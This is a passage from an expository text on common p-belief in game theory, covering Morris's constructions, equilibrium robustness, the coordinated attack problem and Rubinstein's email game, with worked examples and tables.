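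In Morris's construction, each person gets a numbered signal, and E is the event that person 1's signal is not 1. Person 2 p-believes E unless her own signal is 1. Unless his signal is 2, person 1 p-believes that person 2 p-believes E. Person 2 p-believes that in turn unless her signal is 2, and so on. Each longer claim fails at a single signal, and beyond a certain length the claims are true at every signal. Morris makes all the signals up to that point very rare, so the whole list of claims is nearly always true. Common p-belief requires people to p-believe the claims jointly, so a signal deleted at one step stays deleted at the next, first 1, then 1 and 2, and so on. When the deletions reach the frequent signals, a person with one of those signals gives a probability of about one half to the other person having a deleted signal, which is enough to keep the deletions going until no signals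 remain.

It is hard to know how much this matters in practice. With n states, Morris shows, iterated p-belief does imply common belief with a threshold of

1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p)

With six states, iterated 0.999-belief therefore guarantees common belief at 0.936. The guaranteed level can fall to 0.501 only if the model has at least nine states. Morris calculates that his construction needs about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states. He calls both bounds very loose, and the true minimum could be anywhere between them.

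The restriction to r above 1/2 is necessary too. For lower values of r, an event that is very likely to be iterated p-belief is also very likely to be common r-belief, if r is at most p. For example, if the probability that the event is iterated p-belief is 0.99, then by Morris's formula the probability that it is common 0.4-belief is at least 0.97, for any p of at least 0.4.

Common p-belief is the relevant notion for equilibria, but iterated p-belief is also useful. Morris considers two people who play the same game many times and occasionally revise their plans, each choosing the best reply to the other's previous plan. Whether they keep choosing a joint action through all the revisions depends on iterated p-belief.

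### How more information can destroy common belief

Extra information cannot destroy exact common knowledge in these models. When someone learns to tell more states apart, her cells split into smaller pieces. If a cell lay inside a public event, all its pieces do too, so the event is still public.

More information can, however, lower the highest p for which an event is common p-belief. Suppose that in the chain with equal weights, the generals receive no reports or messengers. Each then has a single cell containing all six states and gives E a probability of 5/6 in every state, so E is common 5/6-belief. With the reports and messengers, E is common p-belief only for p up to 1/2, even though both generals now know E in states 2 to 5.

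Morris makes the contrast as large as possible with a chain that has no last state. State 0 has a probability of 0.01 (he allows any small number), and each later state is 0.99 times as likely as the one before. E is again false only in state 0, so it has a probability of 0.99. If the two people have no information, E is common 0.99-belief in every state. If they have the same pattern of cells as before, the higher state in each cell of two neighboring states has slightly less than half of the cell's probability. With p at 1/2 or above, every round deletes the lowest remaining state, and the deletions never stop, so E is not common p-belief in any state. In state 1,000, the two people have 999 levels of knowledge of E but not even common 0.5-belief.

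The information does harm because the two people don't quite share it. Kajii and Morris (1997) analyze a version with continuous signals in *Common p-Belief*. Each of two people observes a number between 0 and 1, on a scale that wraps around so that 1 meets 0. The numbers can differ by up to a small amount, say 0.01, and each person considers every number within that distance of her own equally likely to be the other's. Let E be false only if both numbers are within 0.05 of 0.5.

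If neither of them looks at her number, E is common 0.9-belief, since its prior probability is a little over 0.9. If they look and the numbers are always identical, E is common p-belief for every p whenever it is true. But if the numbers can differ by as much as 0.01, E is never common p-belief for p above 1/2. At p = 0.9, the first step deletes all the numbers within 0.05 of 0.5. Someone whose number is just outside this range thinks the other person's number is about as likely to be inside it as outside, so her number is deleted next. Each round extends the deleted range by 0.008 on either side, and after about sixty rounds it covers the whole scale. If the possible difference is smaller, this takes more rounds, but the deleted range still ends up covering the whole scale.

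An event is *weak* common p-belief when it is common p-belief given people's actual information or some less detailed version of it. The less detailed versions are allowed because people could always ignore what they have learned. Weak common p-belief suits questions about disagreement better than questions about coordination, because a general who has learned that his messenger may be lost can't act as if he didn't know this.

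A recent alternative also measures closeness without checking every cell. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, start from the public-event test and allow two small errors. E is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if:

- for each person, some union of cells differs from B only by states whose total probability is at most δ times that of B, and
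- the part of B outside E has at most ε times the probability of B.

If both errors are zero, B is a public event contained in E, apart from differences of probability zero. As with common p-belief, a definition with infinitely many conditions is equivalent to the finite one.

In the chain with equal weights, let B be states 1 to 5. Person 1's cells fit B exactly. Person 2's cells {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} fit it except for state 0, which is one fifth as likely as B. E is therefore (0.2, 0)-common knowledge on B. If we lengthen the chain to 101 equally likely states, δ falls to 0.01, which looks very close to common knowledge, but E is still not common p-belief at any state for any p above 1/2. The new measure averages over B, so a doubt that arises in only one cell hardly affects it, even though the deletions start in that cell. Pawlowitsch and colleagues designed their measure to bound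 disagreements, and they show how to convert it into weak common p-belief and back. The average is of little help to someone deciding whether to join an attack, because her decision depends on the beliefs in her own cell.

### Certainty and events of probability zero

At p = 1, most of these differences disappear. A person who is certain of each statement on a countably infinite list is also certain that all of them are true, because countably many zero probabilities still add up to zero. Common, iterated, repeated and weak common 1-belief are therefore equivalent.

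Common 1-belief is not quite common knowledge. Common knowledge of E implies common 1-belief of E, but Morris's proof of the converse requires every state to have positive probability. If state 0 is the only state in the chain with probability zero, for example, then {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is an evident 1-belief event but not a public one.

If we removed state 0, E would become common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aumann argued for doing this in 1987, on the grounds that people treat only finitely many states as really possible and give each of them positive probability. Removing the state loses nothing if it represents something that cannot happen. But if someone rounded a small probability down to zero for convenience, E would become common knowledge only because of the rounding.

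With continuous signals, we can't remove every state of probability zero, because any exact number between 0 and 1 has probability zero and nothing would be left. The usual formula for conditioning on a cell can also fail, because it divides by the cell's probability, which can be zero. Kajii and Morris address both problems by treating events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero, and they prove that the endless and finite definitions still agree. As a result, asking whether E is common p-belief in a single state makes sense only if that state has positive probability. Otherwise, one has to ask whether E is common p-belief throughout some event.

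## Working out how much common belief a decision needs

The payoffs of a decision determine how high p has to be. In the attack game, suppose a general gives probability q to the other general joining him in an attack on an unprepared enemy. On average, attacking is worth

q × 1 − (1 − q) × M

and holding back is worth 0. Morris and Shin therefore put the threshold at M/(M + 1), since attacking makes sense only if q is at least that high. With M = 4 it is 0.8. If a defeat costs 99 times as much as a victory gains, it rises to 0.99.

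The second general may not know whether the enemy is prepared, but he needs a threshold only for how likely the first general is to attack, because the first general does know and never attacks a prepared enemy.

### The chain example as a game

In the chain example with M = 4 and equal weights, person 1 is the first general. In state 0 he knows that the enemy is prepared, so he holds back. In the cell {0, 1} the second general gives state 0 a probability of 1/2, so he thinks the first is at most 1/2 likely to attack, and he holds back too. In {1, 2} the first general knows that the enemy is unprepared, but he also knows the second holds back in state 1, so q is again at most 1/2.

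The same reasoning applies to {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. It ends in state 5, where the first general knows that all four messengers arrived but also knows that his colleague will stay in camp. At every step, staying in camp was the only rational choice, so no equilibrium has an attack in any state.

With the weights 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1, the reasoning stops at the cell {1, 2}, because the first general now gives state 2 a probability of 0.9. The following plan is an equilibrium.

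| General | Cell | Probability that the other attacks | Average payoff from attacking | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | {0} | 0 | −4 | Hold back |
| First | {1, 2} | 0.9 | 0.5 | Attack |
| First | {3, 4} | 1 | 1 | Attack |
| First | {5} | 1 | 1 | Attack |
| Second | {0, 1} | 0.5 | −1.5 | Hold back |
| Second | {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | Attack |
| Second | {4, 5} | 1 | 1 | Attack |

Both generals attack in states 2 to 5, which have a combined probability of 12/14, or about 0.86. In state 1 the first general attacks alone and loses 4. He accepts this risk because he can't tell state 1 from state 2, which is much more likely.

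States 2 to 5 are also the states where it is common 0.8-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, shows that in games of this kind, the common p-belief event gives the largest equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium has a joint attack outside it. In one smaller equilibrium, the generals never attack. In another, the first attacks only in {1, 2} and the second only in {2, 3}, so their attacks coincide only in state 2. This is still an equilibrium because each general is 90 percent sure that the other will join him when he attacks, and in every other cell the chance of being joined is at most one half.

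Raising M from 9 to 10 eliminates the largest equilibrium. At M = 9, the threshold is exactly 0.9 and the plan in the table still works. At M = 10, the threshold is about 0.91 and no attack is possible in any state.

### A threshold for any equilibrium

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a threshold for other games. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is best whenever she assigns probability at least p to all the others playing theirs, whatever they might do otherwise. Every equilibrium is 1-dominant, so the useful threshold is the lowest p for which the equilibrium is p-dominant. With M = 4, this is 0.8 for the joint attack and 0.2 for holding back, because a general should hold back unless he is at least 80 percent sure of being joined.

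In a game with finitely many players and actions, a strict equilibrium has a threshold below 1. Suppose a player who abandons her equilibrium action loses at least g if the others play their parts and gains at most L if they don't. If she believes with probability p that they will, keeping to the action is best when p × g ≥ (1 − p) × L, or p ≥ L/(L + g). In the attack equilibrium, g is 1 and L is M, so the threshold is M/(M + 1).

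In their 1989 paper, Monderer and Samet proved the theorem that made common p-belief important to game theorists. They started with a strict equilibrium of a finite game, then let the players be uncertain whether everyone has that game's payoffs. For some p below 1, the uncertain game has an equilibrium in which everyone still takes the original actions in every state where the original payoffs are common p-belief. If such states are very likely, the players very probably take those actions.

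Oyama's lecture notes on Monderer and Samet give a short proof:

1. Choose a p below 1 for which the equilibrium is p-dominant. Let C be the event that the original payoffs are common p-belief.
2. Require everyone who p-believes C to take the original action. Let people with any other information choose freely, and find an equilibrium of this restricted game.
3. Check whether anyone bound by the requirement would rather break it. Such a person gives C a probability of at least p. Since C is an evident p-belief event, everyone else p-believes it whenever it happens and so takes the original action. By p-dominance, her own original action is best.
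4. Everyone else is already choosing a best reply, so the requirement can be dropped and the plan is still an equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium exists, but not that people will choose it. Holding back is also a strict equilibrium of the attack game, so the theorem applies to it too, with a much lower threshold. Two generals with common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared can still both stay in camp, each correctly expecting the other to stay.

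The theorem also requires the event that the payoffs are the original ones to be common p-belief with high probability. It is not enough for the event itself to have high probability. If the equal-weights chain had a million states, the enemy would be unprepared with probability 0.999999, but nobody would ever attack. The theorem does not need a common prior, but without one the relevant states must be likely under each person's own prior.

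The event here is that each player knows that her own payoffs are the original ones. Kajii and Morris (1995) state in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* that similar results hold if players are almost sure of their own payoffs, as long as the payoffs are bounded. Without a bound, a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough loss could outweigh everything else. The theorem also covers only strict equilibria. For other equilibria, Kajii and Morris note that one has to accept plans that are only approximately best replies.

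### Why less than common p-belief is not enough

So far we have seen only that common p-belief is sufficient. Morris shows that it is also necessary in two-person, two-action games like the attack game, a version of results by Shin and colleagues. A general will not attack if he knows that the enemy is prepared, or if he gives probability below p to the states where the other general might still attack. Ruling out these attacks leaves fewer states where the other might attack, which rules out more attacks, and so on. This is the deletion procedure of the previous section, applied to plans. A general can therefore attack only in states where he p-believes that it is common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared.

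The argument assumes only that the generals avoid plans that cannot be worthwhile, expect each other to avoid them, and so on. It doesn't require them to have settled on an equilibrium. So if common p-belief is missing, persuading the generals to expect better of one another won't help unless it also changes their information or their payoffs.

Iterated p-belief, which takes each claim about the other person's beliefs separately, is too weak for this purpose. Morris shows this with a game in which each player gains 9 from joint action and loses 10 by acting alone, so the threshold is 10/19, or about 0.53. He combines it with the numbered signals from the previous section and has one player always prefer the safe action after signal 1. The players then never act, even though they nearly always have iterated p-belief that the payoffs favor joint action, for a p as close to 1 as one likes.

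Shin and colleagues also look at the same process from the other side, asking how far a doubt can spread. The spread starts from an event in which some player is certain to choose the safe action. Each step enlarges the event by adding every cell whose owner gives the current event a probability of at least r. The *belief potential* of the original event is the highest r for which the spread reaches every state. An equilibrium whose p-dominance is below the belief potential is the only one left.

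In the chain with equal weights, state 0 has a belief potential of 1/2, because the two states in each cell along the way are equally likely. Holding back is 0.2-dominant, and 0.2 is below 1/2, so the generals hold back at every state. With the altered weights, the first general's cell {1, 2} gives state 1 a probability of only 0.1. The belief potential falls to 0.1, which is below 0.2, so the argument for holding back stops at that cell. Shin and colleagues show that their criterion also works in games with more than two actions and in games where no player is ever bound to choose the safe action.

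### What a high probability guarantees by itself

Checking common p-belief requires knowing the cells, and outsiders often know only how likely an event is. For low thresholds that can be enough. Kajii and Morris prove that if two people have a common prior, p is below 1/2 and an event has probability 1 − δ, then the event is common p-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)

If δ = 0.01 and p = 0.4, this is 0.97, however the information is divided between them.

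The deletion procedure shows where the formula comes from. It deletes a cell only if the states already deleted make up more than 1 − p of the cell's probability. The rest of the cell is therefore less than p/(1 − p) times as likely as the part already deleted. For p = 0.4 this ratio is 2/3. Starting from an initial doubt of 0.01, the procedure can delete at most another 0.0067, then at most another 0.0044, and so on, so the total, including the initial 0.01, cannot exceed 0.03. At p = 1/2 the ratio reaches 1, so the additions no longer have to shrink and the guarantee no longer holds.

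In this form the bound covers only what Kajii and Morris call simple events. These are combinations of facts, each of which one person can settle from her own information. "The enemy is unprepared" is a simple event, because the first general knows whether it is true. For other events the two-person guarantee weakens to 1 − 2δ/(1 − 2p), or 0.9 in the same example.

With M = 4 the attack game needs 0.8, far too much for the bound. Morris and Shin therefore change the payoffs. Suppose that when the enemy is unprepared, a general who holds back while the other attacks also loses M, perhaps because he would share the blame for the defeat. Attacking is now worth q − (1 − q)M, as before, but holding back is worth −qM. Attacking is at least as good if

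q ≥ M/(2M + 1)

which is always below 1/2. Putting this p into the bound gives a simple result. The fraction (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) becomes M + 1, so it is common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared with probability at least

1 − δ(M + 1)

With M = 4, the threshold is 4/9 and the guarantee is 1 − 5δ. So if the enemy is prepared 1 percent of the time, then under any system of messengers there is an equilibrium in which both generals attack at least 95 percent of the time.

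The guarantee covers the worst possible information, so it can be far too pessimistic about a particular case. In the chain with equal weights, δ is 1/6, and the formula guarantees only a 1/6 probability of a joint attack. But in states 1 to 5 it is common 4/9-belief that the enemy is unprepared, so the generals can attack together in all of them. The second general also has to attack in state 0, since he can't tell it from state 1. Attacking is worth −1.5 on average across those two states, but holding back is worth −2.

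A commander who could bind both generals in advance might give them the same plan even under the original payoffs. The plan succeeds in five states out of six and fails in one, so if a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth -4, it is worth 1/6 on average. Without binding orders, the second general would abandon the plan in {0, 1}, where he would lose nothing by holding back. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination breaks down only if the generals have conflicting interests and decide for themselves after receiving their information. A team's designer can therefore change its incentives or its commitments instead of its beliefs.

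Larger groups make the bound harder to use. Kajii and Morris allow each person a different threshold and require the thresholds to add up to less than 1, so for ten people with equal thresholds, p must be below 0.1. If the sum is 1 or more, an event can have a probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still never be common p-belief.

The common prior is essential here, unlike in the equilibrium theorem. In an example by Kajii and Morris, there are 2,000 states. Person 1's prior puts 99 percent of the probability on odd states, and person 2's puts 99 percent on even states. Each prior is uniform within the odd states and within the even states. Person 1 has the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and person 2 has {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on up to {2000}. E is false only in states 1 and 2, so both people give it a prior probability of 0.999. But in {2, 3} person 2 is 99 percent sure that the state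 is 2, so state 3 is deleted for any p above 0.01. In {3, 4} person 1 is 99 percent sure that the state is 3, so state 4 is deleted too. This continues through state 2000, so E is not common p-belief in any state for any p above 0.01.

Kajii and Morris show that a very small chance of different payoffs can overturn an equilibrium even when it is the game's only one. In their example, three players each choose heads, tails or "safe", which always pays 1/4. Each watches one of the others, in a circle. A player who chooses heads or tails wins 1 if the player she watches shows the other face, loses 1 if that player shows the same face, and gets 0 if that player is safe. In the only equilibrium everyone plays safe, and it is strict. Kajii and Morris then have two of the players prefer a particular face in a few extremely rare states, and arrange the cells so that each player in turn is at least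 2/3 sure which face the one she watches will show. The opposite face is her best choice whenever she is more than 5/8 sure, so nobody plays safe in any state.

Their construction uses an endless supply of states. Kajii and Morris point out that with a bounded number of states, or with independent signals about payoffs, every strict equilibrium would survive a small enough doubt. The chain shows why a bound helps. At p = 0.8, a deletion can move to the next state only if that state is less than 4 times as likely as the one before. If state 0 has probability δ, the six states can all go only if their total is less than

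δ(1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024) = 1,365δ

The weights have to add up to 1, so if δ is below 1/1,365, the deletions must stop before they remove every state. By then they have removed at most 341δ. If the enemy is prepared only once in 10,000 times, the generals have common 0.8-belief that he is unprepared at least 96 percent of the time, whatever the other weights are. Each additional state roughly quadruples the probability that the deletions can remove for a given δ, so the same doubt can reduce common belief much more in a long exchange of confirmations than in a short one.

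### Choosing from a continuous range

These results all concern games with finitely many actions. Morris and Shin give an example with a continuous range of choices in which common p-belief is not enough for any p below 1. The two generals, now retired, meet every weekend on a street in the first general's town that runs from an open-air bar at 0 to an indoor restaurant at 1. Both would like to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather, and the two kinds of weather are equally likely. The first general sees the weather, while the second, who lives in a neighboring town, relies on a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. The weather is therefore always common (1 − ε)-belief.

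If the home general goes to x and the visitor goes to y, the home general's payoff is

- −(x − y)² − y in dry weather
- −(x − y)² + y in wet weather

The visitor's payoff is the same, except that its last term uses x instead of y. The squared term is the loss from missing each other. The last term represents the preference for the bar or the restaurant, but it depends only on where the *other* person goes, so each person cares only about being near the other when choosing his own spot.

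Suppose the visitor plans to go to y(dry) or y(wet), depending on the forecast. With a squared cost, the home general does best at the average of these spots, weighted by their probabilities:

x(dry) = (1 − ε) y(dry) + ε y(wet)

x(wet) = ε y(dry) + (1 − ε) y(wet)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between his two spots is 1 − 2ε times the gap between the visitor's. By the same argument, the visitor's gap is 1 − 2ε times his. Both can be true only if both gaps are zero. So in every equilibrium the generals go to the same spot whatever the weather, and that spot can be anywhere on the street.

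The natural convention is to go to the bar if it looks dry and to the restaurant if it looks wet. With ε = 0.01, this gives the home general an average payoff of 0.48 and the visitor 0.49, while meeting at a fixed spot gives each of them 0. Yet if the visitor follows the convention, the home general does slightly better in dry weather by standing at 0.01, in case the forecast was wrong. The visitor should then move to about 0.02, and the adjustments continue toward the middle.

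Shin and Williamson (1996), in *How Much Common Belief Is Necessary for a Convention?*, generalize the example. According to Morris and Shin, the result is that a convention in which people choose from a continuum can rely only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur. They suggest this may help explain why real conventions, including those of language, tend to ignore much of what each person can observe.

 

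However, the result is a poor guide to an actual Main Street. The home general's first step away from the bar gains him only ε², or 0.0001, and the convention survives if he ignores so small a gain. It also survives if the street has only eleven possible meeting points, a tenth of its length apart. His average loss from missed meetings would then be 0.018 if he stood at 0.1 in dry weather and 0.01 if he stood at the bar, so he stays at the bar and the natural convention is a strict equilibrium. In general, the points need to be more than 2ε apart. Common p-belief fails in the original result because people can adjust their actions by amounts as small as their doubts.

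### When two information structures are close

The results so far compare an uncertain situation with one where the payoffs are common knowledge. One can also compare two uncertain situations, such as a team before and after one member gets a slightly better source. Monderer and Samet (1996), in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, ask when a change in people's cells is small enough to leave their behavior nearly unchanged. It is enough for the old and new cells to nearly match when one person decides alone, but not when a group does.

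In one example, the states are all the integers, and neighboring states are almost equally likely. Player 1's information cells are {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on in both directions, and player 2's are {−1, 0}, {1, 2} and so on. Each player can bet that the state is even, bet that it is odd, or cooperate. A correct bet gives 6 and a wrong one gives 0, while cooperating gives 4 if both players do it and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff from a bet is about 3, so always cooperating is an equilibrium.

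Now suppose player 1 can distinguish state 1,000 from state 1,001, both extremely unlikely. In state 1,000 she bets on "even" and gets 6 for certain. In the cell {999, 1000}, player 2 then expects her to cooperate only about half the time, so cooperating is worth about 2 and he bets instead. Player 1 then has a reason to bet in {998, 999}, and the betting spreads in both directions until nobody cooperates in any state. Unlike the collapse on Main Street, this one doesn't depend on tiny gains. Monderer and Samet calculate that even if the players accept any action whose payoff is within almost 0.1 of the best, they cooperate with probability at most 0.04.

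Their definition of closeness therefore uses common belief. Two cells nearly match if most of the probability of each lies inside the other. Two information structures are close if, with high probability, there is strong common belief that everyone's cells in the two structures nearly match. In the example, the cells match everywhere except in states 1,000 and 1,001, but for p near 1 this match is not common p-belief in any state.

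Monderer and Samet combine the size of the mismatch, the strength of the common belief and its probability into one distance. If the distance is below 0.01 and no payoff exceeds 100 in size, every equilibrium under the old information has a near-equilibrium under the new information that differs from it at most 1 percent of the time. In that near-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than 4 by deviating, given what she knows. They also prove that no looser notion of closeness would preserve near-equilibria in every game. Economists have since studied the same question for information described directly as a distribution over people's beliefs and higher-order beliefs.

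The answer changes if people judge a plan before they learn anything. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan prove in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games* (2012) that when a sequence of slightly changed games approaches a given game, each equilibrium of the given game is the limit of plans that are nearly best in the changed games *on average over all the states*. In the integer example, both players can go on cooperating. Player 1 gives up 2 in each of two states that almost never happen, so her average loss is negligible. But if state 1,000 occurs, she knows it, and 2 is half the payoff from cooperation. For the plan to be nearly best for almost everyone after they receive their information, Jackson and colleagues need beliefs in the changed games to approach the original ones in a stronger sense. A team that can commit in advance may therefore manage with much less common belief than one whose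 members reconsider after receiving their information.

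## Choosing messages that create common belief

So far we have taken the generals' information as given. But people who need to act together can often choose how to communicate, and some methods create far more common belief than others.

### Why messengers can't guarantee a joint attack

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the coordinated attack problem in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) presents a version in which two generals will each attack only if he is sure that the other will. The first sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", the second confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Any messenger might be captured. Even if they all get through, the generals can't agree to attack, however many messages they exchange.

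To see why, suppose some set of rules sometimes produces a joint attack and never a lone one. Of all the cases where the generals attack, take one in which the fewest messages arrive. At least one must arrive, because without any message the second general has no reason to attack. The sender of the last message to arrive doesn't know that it got through, so he would also have attacked if it had been lost. Since the rules never allow a lone attack, the other general would have attacked too. The generals would then have attacked together with one fewer message arriving, which contradicts the choice of a case with the fewest.

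The proof needs only the possibility of loss, so it works just as well if one messenger in a billion gets lost.

Halpern and Moses connect the problem to common knowledge. A general who attacks knows he is doing so, and under rules that never allow a lone attack, he also knows that the other is attacking. "Both attack" is then a public event, which makes it common knowledge whenever it happens. But unreliable messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. Two generals with a shared clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they would have this without any messages. Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem either if the messengers' travel times are uncertain.

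Generals who accept a small risk of attacking alone can do much better. In the comparison below, the enemy is prepared 1 time in 10, each message independently has a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost, and M = 4. At that value of M, a general should attack only if he is at least 80 percent sure of being joined.

### One message and no reply

Morris and Shin consider a simple arrangement. If the enemy is unprepared, the first general sends one message to say so, and the second doesn't reply. There are three states.

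| State | Probability | First general | Second general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy prepared, no message | 0.100 | Holds back | Holds back |
| Enemy unprepared, message lost | 0.009 | Attacks | Holds back |
| Enemy unprepared, message arrives | 0.891 | Attacks | Attacks |

The plan in the table is an equilibrium. When the enemy is unprepared, the first general is 99 percent sure that his message will arrive, so his expected payoff from attacking is 0.99 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95. If the second general receives the message, he knows that the first will attack, so he attacks too. If he receives nothing, he believes with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, that the enemy is prepared, so he stays in camp. The generals attack together in about 89 percent of cases, and the first attacks alone in just under 1 percent.

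When the message arrives, the second general knows it has, and the first is 99 percent sure. "The message arrives" is therefore an evident 0.99-belief event, and it is common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared. But the generals have only one level of knowledge, because the first doesn't know that the second knows the enemy is unprepared.

There is still another equilibrium, in which nobody ever attacks, but the wording of the message can help the generals avoid it. If the first general writes "The enemy is unprepared and I will attack at dawn", the second has little reason to doubt him, since a general who meant to stay in camp would gain nothing if his colleague attacked alone and lost.

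The first general can reduce the risk further by sending a second messenger with the same news. Both messengers get lost only once in 10,000 times, so this raises the common belief to 0.9999. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, credit Chwe and De Jaegher with showing earlier that such repetition can make joint action possible. They add that using several channels can also help if messages arrive or fail together often enough, because people are then less uncertain about which message failed.

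### Automatic confirmations

Asking for a confirmation can cause problems, as a game published by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1989 shows. If conditions favor the joint action, one player's computer sends an e-mail to the other's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent, and then decides whether to take the joint action.

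Morris and Shin show that if the generals use this system, neither will ever attack. The reasoning spreads as it did in the chain with equal weights.

1. **The second general has received nothing.** The enemy is prepared with probability of about 0.92. Even if the first general would attack an unprepared enemy, attacking is worth at most 0.08 − 0.92 × 4, or about −3.6. The second general holds back.
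2. **The first general has sent a message and received no confirmation.** Either his message got lost, in which case the second general holds back by step 1, or the confirmation did.
3. **The second general has received one message, but no answer to his confirmation.** Either his confirmation got lost, in which case the first general holds back by step 2, or the answer did. And so on without end.

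From step 2 on, the calculation is always the same. Let ε be the chance that a message gets lost. A general's last message gets lost with probability ε. With probability (1 − ε)ε it arrives but the answer gets lost. Since he has heard nothing, one of these must have happened, and the probability that his own message got lost is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, the probability that the general's own message was lost is 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.5025. He is therefore at most 49.75 percent sure of being joined, and his expected payoff from attacking is at most 0.4975 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1.5. More reliable messengers don't help, because 1/(2 − ε) stays above one half however small ε is. They make a missing reply rarer, but when no reply comes, the general's message is still more likely to have been lost than the reply.

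The collapse doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, repeat the argument with a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, and the risky action has an expected payoff below −1 at each step.

The confirmations do harm because the first general doubts that his message arrived when he doesn't receive one. With a single message, he expects no answer and stays 99 percent sure that it arrived. With confirmations, he becomes certain 98 percent of the time. In the other 2 percent he hears nothing, and his confidence falls to just under one half, too low for him to attack. The second general has to allow for this when he decides, and the first has to allow for the second's caution. As a result, they do not attack together even when dozens of messages arrive.

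The generals would do better with no messages at all. The second would then be 90 percent sure that the enemy is unprepared, which is enough for him to attack every time if he expects the first to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared. His average payoff would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. The collapse also requires fairly reliable messengers. If more than about 44 percent of messages got lost, a second general who had heard nothing would still be at least 80 percent sure that the enemy was unprepared, and the same plan would work.

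### Why many levels of knowledge can mislead

On average, 99 messages arrive before one gets lost, so the generals typically have dozens of levels of knowledge that the enemy is unprepared. But this fact is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. It becomes common 0.4975-belief once the first message arrives, and further messages do not raise this figure. Liang describes the result as a sharp discontinuity, because a joint attack is an equilibrium under common knowledge but not under any finite number of levels of knowledge.

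The discontinuity disappears if the number of messages is limited. Suppose the exchange stops after two messages, the original and one confirmation. The second general doesn't expect an answer to his confirmation, so he remains 99 percent sure that it arrived. In the best equilibrium, he attacks if he receives the original message, and the first general attacks if he receives the confirmation. With a higher limit, the unravelling continues until the last message, whose sender expects no answer, and the generals attack together only if every message arrives.

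| Most messages allowed | Levels of knowledge if all arrive | Common belief if all arrive | Probability of a joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.882 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.814 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.329 |
| No limit | – | – | 0 |

Each extra confirmation thus adds a level of knowledge and makes a joint attack less likely. Rubinstein noticed that limiting the number of messages brings back equilibria with joint action (mentioned in Lederman 2017, *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*). But the generals must share an understanding of this limit. If they merely happen to stop after ten messages, each may still wonder what the silence means.

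Coordination also depends on who informs whom. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that if a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other, they can take the risky action with at most mutual knowledge, provided that messages seldom fail. If a mediator sent each general a separate message with the same 1 percent chance of loss, a general who received his would be 99 percent sure that the other had received one too. They could attack together in about 88 percent of cases, although neither would ever know that the other knew.

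### Generals who follow orders

If the generals can be relied on to follow a plan, even endless confirmations do little harm. Morris and Shin compare three plans and count a failed attack as a joint loss of M, whoever attacks. With the numbers used here, the plans give the following results.

| Plan | Joint attack | Failed attack | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacks if the enemy is unprepared; second always attacks | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
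| First attacks if the enemy is unprepared; second attacks if he has received a message | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.855 |
| Each attacks only if he has received a message | 0.882 | 0.009 | 0.846 |

The middle plan is the best of the three. It works the same way as sending a single message, since the generals ignore all the confirmations. A first general who decides for himself can't be trusted to ignore them, because if no confirmation arrives, he would rather let the second general attack alone. Obedient generals don't need common p-belief when they attack, as long as messages usually arrive.

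A low average risk doesn't protect the generals if the enemy can choose which messengers to capture. Under the best of these plans, he would capture the first one every time, and the first general would always attack alone. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a method by computer scientists George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that limits the risk from such an enemy. The generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. One of them secretly rolls a fair die with R sides and includes the result in his messages. Each general keeps a running count of what he knows about the other's knowledge, and attacks only if he has learned the number on the die and his count has reached it. The two counts never differ by more than one, so at most one result of the die can make the generals act differently. Since the enemy can't see the die, the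 risk that one general attacks alone is at most 1/R, or 1 percent with 100 rounds.

The count in this method corresponds to a finite level of knowledge, so here more levels bring the generals closer to safe coordination. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also prove that no method can guarantee a risk below 1/R, which closes a small gap left by Varghese and Lynch. But the method relies on the generals obeying it, and a general whose count has only just reached the number might suspect that the other's has not, and prefer to stay in camp.

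### Small errors in observing the payoffs

Generals who decide for themselves can avoid the trap by turning off the confirmations, but they have less control over errors in what each of them observes. Morris and Shin report that giving each player a slightly noisy signal of the payoffs, a simple setup that the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) studied, has the same consequences as the endless confirmations.

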